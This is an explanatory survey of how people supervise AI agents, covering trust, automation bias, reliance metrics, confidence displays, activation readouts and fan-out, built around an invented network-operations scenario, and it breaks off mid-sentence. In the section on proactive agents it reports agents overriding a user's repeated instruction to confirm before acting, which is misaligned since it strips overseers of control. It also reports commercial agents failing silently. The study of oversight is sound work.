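# Interfaces for people who supervise AI agents: trust, transparency and oversight

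## From operating software to supervising agents

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It runs commands, reads files, queries databases or operates a browser, and chooses each step based on what the last one returned. The operator is the person responsible for what one or more agents do while they work. The operational system is whatever the agents work on, such as a telephone network, the code behind a running service or a live website, where a wrong step has consequences outside the conversation. An interface for supervising agents has to let the operator start work, follow it and correct it, which is awkward because the operator is mostly not doing the work.

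Ordinary software does nothing between one human action and the next. A spreadsheet, for example, recalculates when someone changes a cell. A decision aid, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, also offers a judgement, but the doctor still has to act on it. The designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) mostly described acceptable uses of a language model in roughly the same way, with the model supplying provisional material and a human making the decision and answering for the outcome. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

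An agent takes actions itself. By the time the operator looks, it may have taken thirty steps, each depending on the one before, and some may already have changed the operational system. The operator therefore has to judge a course of action that is already under way. The line between agents and decision aids blurs when an agent must ask before every command, or when everybody accepts a decision aid's advice. But supervising an agent that acts without asking is a very different job from weighing a decision aid's advice.

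Most agent interfaces combine the same few parts. In the chat, the operator gives instructions in ordinary language and the agent replies. The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, and the operator can often edit it before work begins. The trace records the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons. A permission prompt is a request for the operator to approve an action before the agent takes it. A live view shows the screen or browser the agent is using, sometimes with a way to take over. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes a browser agent from OpenAI whose user takes control by hovering over the virtual browser. A dashboard lists all running tasks and their states. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built one for programmers that sits beside their usual coding tools and marks the agents waiting for an answer.

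### An invented night at the network desk

The following case is invented. One operator works the night shift at a regional internet provider's network operations desk, with six agents that diagnose and repair network faults. Each agent can read alarms, logs, configuration files and fault tickets, run tests on network equipment and draft a repair. The agents may restart a failed monitoring probe on their own, but they need the operator's approval to change a live router.

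At two in the morning, a large part of one city goes offline, and about three hundred alarms arrive within two minutes. The operator assigns five of the agents to the outage. Agent 1 sorts the alarms, agent 2 compares recent configuration changes, agent 3 tests the links into the city, agent 4 checks power and equipment at the sites, and agent 5 looks for a way to route traffic around the damage. Agent 6 is halfway through repairing a router in another town and continues that work. At 02:09, agent 2 proposes undoing a routing change that an engineer made at 01:40 and gives a fluent account of why that change caused the outage. Agent 4's trace, which the operator has not opened, contains a 01:58 power alarm from a building in the city. The operator does not yet know whether the routing change or the power alarm is the one that matters.

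### Supervisory control

Decades before language models, engineers called this kind of work supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, used the term for an arrangement in which a person programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer controls a process from moment to moment. For example, a pilot sets and changes the course that an autopilot holds. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit, deep-sea robots and the monitoring of hospital patients. In all these jobs, the operator's decisions could have very serious consequences, and the operator had to take in a lot of information fast and draw complicated inferences from it.

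Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages. The supervisor plans by working out goals, constraints and a strategy, then teaches the machine by translating the plan into instructions it can execute. The supervisor then monitors the execution, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from the episode. An intervention may lead back to teaching, and the supervisor uses the lessons learned in the next plan.

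Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. Sheridan's stages still applied, but with changes. Teaching at the outset mostly became part of planning, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. Checking the finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring, became a separate stage. The developers also insisted on a waiting stage, which Sheridan's scheme lacks. While the agent runs, they plan the next task or, as one developer said, watch YouTube.

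Park and colleagues also sorted 1,114 passages from 30 Reddit threads by stage, and 366 of them concerned review, against 73 for monitoring. These counts show what developers write about, in threads the researchers chose for being rich in such material, and don't measure time spent. Still, they suggest that supervisors examine results closely and check work in progress only occasionally. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed estimated that 45.3% of their coding now consisted of running several agent sessions in parallel, and that only 6.1% involved no AI. The researchers had recruited people inside their own organisation who regularly run parallel sessions, so the figures describe enthusiasts. One of the developers reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

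### How much the machine does, and of what

Automation comes in degrees, and a 1978 scale that Sheridan helped devise had ten levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that the level has to be considered separately for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can combine four different levels. Their main criterion for choosing a level was its effect on human performance, since automation changes what people do and can require new coordination. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria.

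The autonomy of the agents at the invented network desk varies with the task and the equipment. They collect alarms and logs with no human involvement and analyse them with almost none. An agent proposes a repair, which the operator can reject. The operator carries out router repairs almost entirely by hand, while repairs to monitoring probes are fully automatic.

The difference that matters most to an operator is between being "in the loop" and "on the loop", as the two roles are commonly called. A human in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, so the work stops until that person responds. A human on the loop lets the system act on its own, but watches it and steps in when needed. The operator in the example is in the loop for routers and on the loop for probes.

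Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, use a finer ladder for networks. At C0, humans select and approve every substantive action. At C1, the system proposes actions and a human approves them. At C2, the system handles routine matters within set limits and passes unusual or risky cases to a human. At C3, it acts across a broader scope without approval of individual actions, within explicit policy and safety constraints. At C4, the network governs itself within a declared domain. They keep this ladder separate from the ones for knowledge, reasoning and interface because a system can be excellent at reading logs and have no authority to change anything. Parasuraman and colleagues separated their four functions for much the same reason.

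Network operations are now roughly at that stage, by their account. Network staff became supervisors early. AT&T opened a Network Control Center in New York in 1962, and later centres added alarms that fired when a measurement crossed a threshold. Staff still had to pull together logs, tickets, network maps and written procedures, and work out what they meant. Language models are now taking over much of this work. NetAssistant turns an operator's question into a prepared diagnostic routine and runs it against monitoring data. BiAn, used in Alibaba Cloud's production network, ranks the devices most likely to have failed and explains the ranking. Confucius assembles whole procedures from existing tools and has run in production for two years, with more than 60 applications.

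Authority has moved much less. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a proposal, such as a diagnosis or a drafted configuration change, from commit authority, the power to approve a proposal for the live network. In the systems they reviewed, commit authority stays with operators or established authorisation processes. They rate the diagnostic assistants at C0, and Confucius is the only system built around a language model that they rate as high as C2. They conclude that the available evidence does not yet support giving such agents end-to-end authority over operational networks. Most of the evidence for the deployed systems comes from production reports, which show that people use a system but not how well they catch its mistakes.

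The operator's job is shifting from finding the fault to judging a written account of it. At 02:09, the screen already shows the operator a diagnosis, with a button under it.

### Situation awareness and automation bias

Whether the operator should press the button depends on what psychologists call situation awareness. The standard account, *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995), divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what is likely to happen next. Each level depends on the one before. The operator has perceived the outage and the routing change but not the power alarm, so their understanding may be coherent but wrong. If it is wrong, their forecast of what will happen once the routing change is removed will be wrong too.

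Handing over work can weaken this awareness even when the screen shows all the facts. The human-factors design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively and should have meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Experimental results are more mixed. In the simulated control task behind *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people benefited most when the machine took over implementation, as long as everything ran normally. When the automation failed, people who had not been doing the implementation themselves recovered worse. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and was associated with higher situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The effect of automation therefore depends on which part of the work the operator gives up, and it may reverse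 when the automation fails.

Automation bias, a separate problem, is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into commission (acting on wrong advice) and omission (missing a problem because the system did not point it out). The operator makes an error of commission if the power failure is the real cause and they approve the change based on agent 2's account, with the power alarm one click away. If agent 6's repair goes wrong in the other town and nobody looks because no alert appears, that is an error of omission.

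Much of the early research concerned pilots. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. People's expectations of themselves are evidently a poor guide to how they will act in this situation. A second crew member did not reduce the bias, which suggests that adding another person to check the automation may not solve the problem.

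### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic explanation of why supervision is hard. Bainbridge argues that designers regard humans as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, which amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

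Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After months of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

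Someone taking over a process also needs to know its current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by then, so the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average.

Bainbridge also saw problems with relying on people to monitor automation. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when they fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible when the computer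 is there because it decides faster and better than a person, since the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Some studies support her argument, but no study has tested all of it. With agents, the boredom may take a different form, because an agent's trace is a large amount of text, little of which matters. Long and colleagues cite a measurement of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. The impossible task also looks somewhat less impossible when the operator can test the result without following the reasoning. For example, the operator can check whether the city is back online, although only after the change is made. Her point about skill seems to apply almost unchanged. An operator who has spent a year approving diagnoses has had little practice in making them, but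 will need to make one when the agents are wrong or disagree.

Agents that fail often would at least keep their operators in practice. Bainbridge observed this in plants with frequent alarms and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if hands-on control was unrealistic. Some developers have started doing part of the work by hand on their own initiative. One developer in the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues collected still writes the tricky architectural parts by hand because it "forces you to understand what the agent is actually building".

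## Trust, reliance and how an interface signals reliability

An operator who supervises six agents cannot redo all their work and has to take some of it on trust. In everyday speech, "trust" covers three different things. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, the operator's expectation that an agent will do what is needed in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving an agent's proposal or leaving the agent alone for twenty minutes. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, roughly how often it gets the task at hand right and follows its instructions.

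Trust, reliance and reliability can each change without the others. At the invented network desk, an operator who doubts agent 2 may still approve its routing change at 02:09 because a city is offline and there is no time to investigate. Another operator may trust agent 2 but reject the change because company rules forbid routing changes at night. Neither decision affects how likely agent 2 is to be right.

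The definition of trust as an attitude comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They found that earlier writers had used the word for a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, and they arranged these in a sequence. A person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, situation awareness and self-confidence also influence the action, and an operator may lack the time to switch on a machine they trust.

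Questionnaires about trust predict behaviour only loosely. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was .425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who used the evidence behind the advice tended to report lower reliance. The correlation doesn't show whether checking evidence makes people warier or wary people check more evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they should. Someone may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them.

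### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In their account, appropriate trust also depends on resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator who trusts an agent that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust agent 2 to find a recent configuration change but not to judge what that change caused, and might trust it less during a flood of three hundred alarms than on a quiet night.

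Overtrust and distrust are attitudes. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding behaviours misuse, meaning over-reliance on automation, and disuse, meaning neglect of it. In a well-known case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them.

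According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the fault is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 network links, 10 of which are faulty. It catches every fault and wrongly flags only 1% of the healthy links. About 100 of its 110 or so alarms are then false, so it is fairly reasonable for an operator to learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They thought abuse could push operators into both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers partly to blame for bad reliance.

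One result that Lee and See describe suggests that hiring suspicious people to deal with misuse could backfire. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The difference, which surprised researchers, appeared in a condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

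### Counting right and wrong approvals

Measuring reliance requires knowing which of the agent's proposals were right. Over-reliance is the share of wrong proposals that the operator accepted, and under-reliance is the share of right proposals that the operator rejected.

Suppose the agents at the network desk propose 200 changes to live routers over several months, and 190 are right and 10 are wrong. The operator decides as follows.

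| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right changes | 186 | 4 | 190 |
| Wrong changes | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| All changes | 193 | 7 | 200 |

The operator approves 96.5% of the changes. They reject 4 of the 190 correct changes (about 2% under-reliance) and approve 7 of the 10 faulty ones (70% over-reliance). Overall, 94.5% of the decisions are correct, compared with 95% if the operator had approved everything unread.

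By that count, the review does slight harm, but the count treats every mistake as equally bad. At a network desk, a wrong change can cut off a town, while a wrongly rejected one usually causes some delay. Suppose each wrong change takes ten hours to repair, each wrongly rejected change causes a half-hour delay, and each review takes two minutes. Approving everything leads to 100 hours of repairs. With the review, there are 70 hours of repairs, 2 hours of delays and a little under 7 hours of reading, so the operator saves about 21 hours. If a wrong change took less than about three hours to repair, the review would lose more time than it saved.

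The operator also shows some ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. Three of the seven rejected changes were wrong, compared with one in twenty overall, and someone who rejected seven at random would most likely have caught none. The 70% over-reliance rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten cases, and the operator's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A better estimate requires more wrong proposals, which is one reason to plant known errors among the real proposals.

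A figure of this size is plausible. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40% of the time, and 37.7% when the advice came with an explanation. They were not responsible for a real network, so the results show that high over-reliance is possible but not how common it is at work.

In practice, under-reliance is harder to detect than over-reliance. When an approved change breaks something, someone usually notices eventually. A rejected change never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have worked unless someone else makes it later. The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it is little help in detecting either mistake. If it rises as an operator gains experience, the agents may have improved or the operator may have stopped reading the changes.

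### The missing first answer

Neither rate shows why the operator accepted a correct proposal. The agent may have corrected a mistaken view, or the operator may have already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed two measures that avoid the problem. To apply them, the researcher asks each participant for an answer, shows them the AI's advice and then asks again.

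*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates both measures as ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial answers that the person corrects when the AI's advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right initial answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong. If a participant starts out wrong on 40 questions that the AI gets right, and ends up right on 30 of them, relative AI reliance is 75%. If the same participant starts out right on 10 questions that the AI gets wrong, and stays right on 4, relative self-reliance is 40%. Both ratios exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because those cases don't show how the person responds to advice.

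These measures have spread quickly. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used them, and 20 of the 22 asked for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Asking for an answer first works well when the task is to judge whether a hotel review is genuine, but it fits agents poorly because the operator generally has no first answer. At 02:09 the operator has not diagnosed the outage, and doing so would mean reading the logs and testing the links, which is the work they gave to the agents.

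Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice may also change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. Raees and Papangelis list few techniques that have improved reliance, and among them are techniques that force people to think before accepting advice. An experiment that makes everyone commit to a diagnosis first could therefore be studying operators who are more alert than they would be at work. An agent's work is also seldom a single answer. An operator may be happy with twenty-eight of thirty steps, correct one and miss the fault in another, and it is then hard to say whether the advice was right.

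For agents at work, the simpler rates of over-reliance and under-reliance seem the better choice, because a team can calculate them from decisions that operators already make. These rates cannot separate good judgement from lucky agreement, but a log of what the operator opened before deciding would partly fill that gap. If the operator approved agent 2's change without opening agent 4's trace, the approval was not based on the power alarm, whatever the outcome.

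The people in these experiments also differ from operators. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, and many gave them tasks unrelated to anything they knew. An experienced network engineer might catch more of the agents' mistakes, or might be busier and catch fewer.

### Confidence, wording and tone

An operator who has not checked an agent's work has to estimate its reliability from what the interface shows. The most direct signal is a stated confidence, such as "90% sure that the routing change caused the outage". Stated confidence should be calibrated, so that proposals marked 90% are right nine times in ten. It should also discriminate, with higher numbers on right proposals than on wrong ones. If the agents at the network desk had marked all 200 changes "95% sure", they would have been perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not have used the numbers to find the ten wrong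 changes.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence that their words give to readers. It measured a model's confidence by the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. The study used multiple-choice questions for two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and short trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o, selected so that the models' confidence was high for some and low for others. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

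Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about their reliability, but their explanations failed to convey most of it to readers.

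In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose and fell with the stated certainty. Participants also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare statement of the answer and its certainty, but the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that explains its diagnosis in four paragraphs may therefore gain trust merely because the explanation is long.

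Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matches its hedging to the model's internal confidence by keeping, after the experiment, only the trials in which the wording happened to match. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising but unproven, because no participant used such a system. Matching did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, about which they knew little. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

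This suggests that a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. The operator at the network desk can open another trace, run a test or telephone the building, whereas a layperson who learns that a physics answer is doubtful has no way to check it. Even so, the evidence on confidence displays is not encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list showing people the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one experiment on it.

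Preregistered tests in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models were still overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An agent's stated confidence is therefore most inflated on difficult jobs, where its supervisor most needs a warning. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates.

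An imperfect signal could still direct the operator's attention. Suppose the interface flags proposals with low confidence, and it flags 8 of the 10 wrong changes and 19 of the 190 right ones. The operator then has 27 proposals to examine closely instead of 200, and about 30% of them are wrong instead of 5%. But an operator who assumes that unflagged proposals are safe will approve the two wrong changes that weren't flagged, which is an error of omission. The 19 false flags also bring back the problem of disuse.

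Tone is a weaker guide to reliability than any of this, because a language model can write fluently whether or not it is right. But people still respond to it. Lee and See report that dominant users prefer software that uses phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer "Perhaps you should do this". People may therefore accept a proposal more readily because its tone matches their personality, even though that has no bearing on whether the proposal is correct.

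Interfaces often give no usable signal of reliability. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Fourteen of them ran into at least one operational error. In these cases Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. One participant noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist. Participants still judged both agents generously, even when tasks failed. They were all new to agents and the tasks were simple, so novelty may explain some of this goodwill. Even so, user satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, particularly when a stalled agent looks the same on the screen as a working one.

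### Track records

A track record is useful because it need not depend on what the agent writes about itself. Lee and See call this kind of information "performance", meaning what a machine does and has done. They distinguish it from "process", which is how the machine works, and "purpose", which is why its designers built it. Trust based on several of these tends to be steadier than trust based on only one, which can be volatile.

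The simplest way to show a track record is a single percentage, but it can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose that 160 of the 200 router changes were routine edits, of which the agents got 158 right, and the other 40 were routing changes, of which they got 32 right. The agents were right 95% of the time overall, but almost 99% of the time on routine edits and only 80% on routing changes. At 02:09, the operator is looking at a routing change. In Lee and See's terms, the single percentage encourages trust with low functional specificity. A separate figure for each kind of task would help.

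Splitting the record makes each sample smaller, so the display also has to show the number of cases. An agent that has succeeded twenty times out of twenty could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%. Past results may also stop applying when the supplier replaces the underlying model or when conditions change. For example, a record from quiet nights is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a night with three hundred alarms.

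The record's usefulness depends largely on what it counts as a success. Approvals are easy to count, but a record based on them would show 193 good changes out of 200, including the seven wrong changes that the operator approved and excluding the four right ones that the operator rejected. The operator's over-reliance would then count as evidence that the agents are reliable. A useful record needs outcomes, such as whether the link came back and stayed up, so a change can't be scored until its outcome is known.

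### Showing users what happens inside a model

An interface could display measurements from inside a model instead of relying on the model's words or its past behavior. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built such an interface for a chatbot that ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They wanted to turn the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, into readings for six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

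For each trait, they instructed the model to show it in some answers and its opposite in others, which gave 400 responses. They discarded responses that did not clearly express the intended trait, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, v, in the space of activations. To score the chatbot at any point in a conversation, they took the activation a at the end of the user's latest message and calculated how far it extends along v, as (a · v) / ‖v‖². The score is therefore available before the chatbot writes its reply. To test the scores, they instructed the model to show each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores tracked the requested level with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait.

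The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations. In the first, nobody saw any readings. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a circular chart that the interface calculated once from the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw a chart that changed with every message, alongside a history panel and a notice of the largest swing. Before and after each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on the six traits. The main measure was the typical distance between the ratings after the chat and the average internal scores, on a scale from –1 to 1.

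Participants who saw no chart misjudged the scores by roughly 0.6 to 0.7, and their ratings after the first chat were less accurate than their predictions before it. Either chart reduced the error by about a third of a standard deviation compared with no chart (d = –0.36), and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount (d = –0.32, p = .037). People who saw no chart also grew more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while those who saw a chart did not.

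The study's main weakness is its standard of correctness. Karny and colleagues scored participants against the same activations that the charts displayed, so part of the improvement may come from people reading the chart. They reply that participants had to combine many readings into one judgement of the whole conversation. This is a fair reply for the changing chart, but it doesn't show that the scores are the right standard. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, while its internal score for empathy averaged –0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant, but if the replies did read as kind, the score could just as well be missing part of what users mean by empathy.

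Another participant, who had the fixed chart, noticed that it showed mild empathy while the chatbot seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The scores for that conversation had turned negative after the chart was drawn. An out-of-date chart can therefore be worse than none for a user who believes it, and one participant with the fixed chart stuck closely to what it showed.

None of this work tested an agent that repairs networks. An operator would want a reading of reliability, closer to "this change is likely to be wrong", rather than one of empathy or sycophancy. Karny and colleagues propose a dashboard of this kind for long-running agents as future work. A fair test would compare operators' judgements with what the agents' changes did to the network.

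### How one misjudged step affects trust

An agent can also get the task right but overstep its authority, and people seem to mind this a good deal. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that start work before anyone asks. Thirty students and professionals read scenarios, including four logs of a simulated week, and gave ratings after days 2, 4 and 7.

In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first, and on day 3 the user repeats the instruction. On day 4 the agent adds a session without asking, then tells the user. The session fits the user's calendar, so the agent's only mistake is not asking.

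Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overriding them, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent went the other way. When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). One participant said that after a single wrong action an agent has to behave well "for a long time" to recover trust.

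The participants were reading about agents rather than using them, and they rated their trust without having to act on it. The logs also ended after a week, so it is unknown how long the loss of trust lasts. The drop doesn't look irrational. When an agent ignores an instruction it has received twice, that is evidence about whether it follows instructions, but very little evidence about whether it can read a calendar. An operator with well-calibrated trust would trust it less to follow instructions and about as much as before to read a calendar. An interface might help by recording the two separately, so that an operator can withdraw an agent's permission to act alone and still use its diagnoses.

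Oversteps of this kind may be common. Oh and colleagues also tested nine models in simulated versions of such weeks. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, matched the simulated user's preferred degree of independence in only 52.4% of cases. The researchers' language-model judges barely registered the problem, and their trust ratings mostly followed the quality of the work. A team that tests its interface on simulated users could easily miss what bothered the human participants most.

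### Trust in several agents

Each of those logs concerned one agent. An operator with six has to decide what one agent's failure implies about the other five. Suppose agent 6 botches the router repair in the other town. An operator with component-specific trust becomes warier of only agent 6, while one with system-wide trust treats the six as a single system and becomes warier of them all. Lee and See call this a difference in functional specificity.

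People can keep such judgements separate when they judge other people. Lee and See report that trust in people generally shows no reliable relationship with trust in a particular person, and that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on different things from their trust in the organisation. It is less clear that people can do the same with agents. An operator can tell colleagues apart by their faces, reputations and histories, but has much less to go on with six agents that write in the same style in the same window.

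Pooling trust leads operators to misjudge agents that differ in reliability. Suppose agent 4 is right 99% of the time, agent 5 is right 80% of the time, and they do equal amounts of work. An operator who merges them will form an impression of about 90%, then waste time double-checking agent 4 and let through too many of agent 5's mistakes. One visible failure can also lead the operator to check all six agents needlessly during an outage, when there is the least time to spare.

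Yet agents resemble each other in ways that colleagues do not, so one agent's failure is sometimes a reason to be wary of others. If agent 6 failed because the configuration database was out of date, every agent that reads the database is suspect, including agent 2, whose diagnosis depends on it. If the underlying language model misreads one manufacturer's commands, all the agents that run on that model probably share the fault. But if a test instrument that only agent 6 uses was broken, the other five are as reliable as before. To judge which agents to doubt, the operator needs to see not just a red mark beside agent 6's name but the cause of the failure, once someone has found it, and which other agents use the same model, data or tools.

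## How many agents one operator can supervise

Doubting each agent separately takes attention, and attention limits how many agents an operator can supervise. Robotics researchers call this limit fan-out, the number of robots (here, agents) that one operator can keep working effectively at the same time. Their simple formula for estimating fan-out is too optimistic, for reasons that matter for interface design.

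### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich set out the formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They start with a simple robot that drives in the compass direction its user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The user can do something else in the meantime. Averaged over many trips, the robot's effectiveness declines the longer nobody attends to it, and it declines faster where the obstacles are closer together. Neglect time is how long the robot's effectiveness takes to fall below the minimum the user will accept. Interaction time is how long the user must then attend to the robot before leaving it alone again.

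With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, each robot takes up a share IT / (IT + NT) of the user's time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each agent at the invented network desk works acceptably alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's time. During those ten minutes, the operator can attend to five other agents for two minutes each and return to the first just as it needs help. The formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents, which leaves the operator no idle time.

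Two minutes is probably too low, because an interaction involves more than typing an answer. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They suspected that working out the situation, which they call context acquisition, limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. An operator who turns from agent 6's router to agent 2's routing change has to recall what agent 2 was working on, what it has tried and which equipment is involved. If that takes a minute at every switch, interaction time rises to three minutes and fan-out drops to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3.

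These times are hard to measure because nobody can see whether a user is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich suggest, among other methods, giving people more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the formula in reverse to calculate interaction effort from the measured fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat managing extra robots as one of the second tasks an operator could do in the free time that an autonomous robot leaves.

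Fan-out can rise without any more work getting done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the agents at the network desk worked at half speed and could run for twenty minutes, the formula would give eleven agents, with ten working at any moment, but those ten would do no more work than five at full speed.

The formula also assumes that every interruption is necessary. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that it assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. If half the agents' requests at the network desk were unnecessary but took just as long to handle, each agent would interrupt every five minutes, and fan-out would be 3.5.

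### Agents that wait for the operator

In the basic formula, each agent needs attention exactly when the operator becomes free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for drones. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it, and that wait is already part of interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell add the last two together as waiting time, WT:

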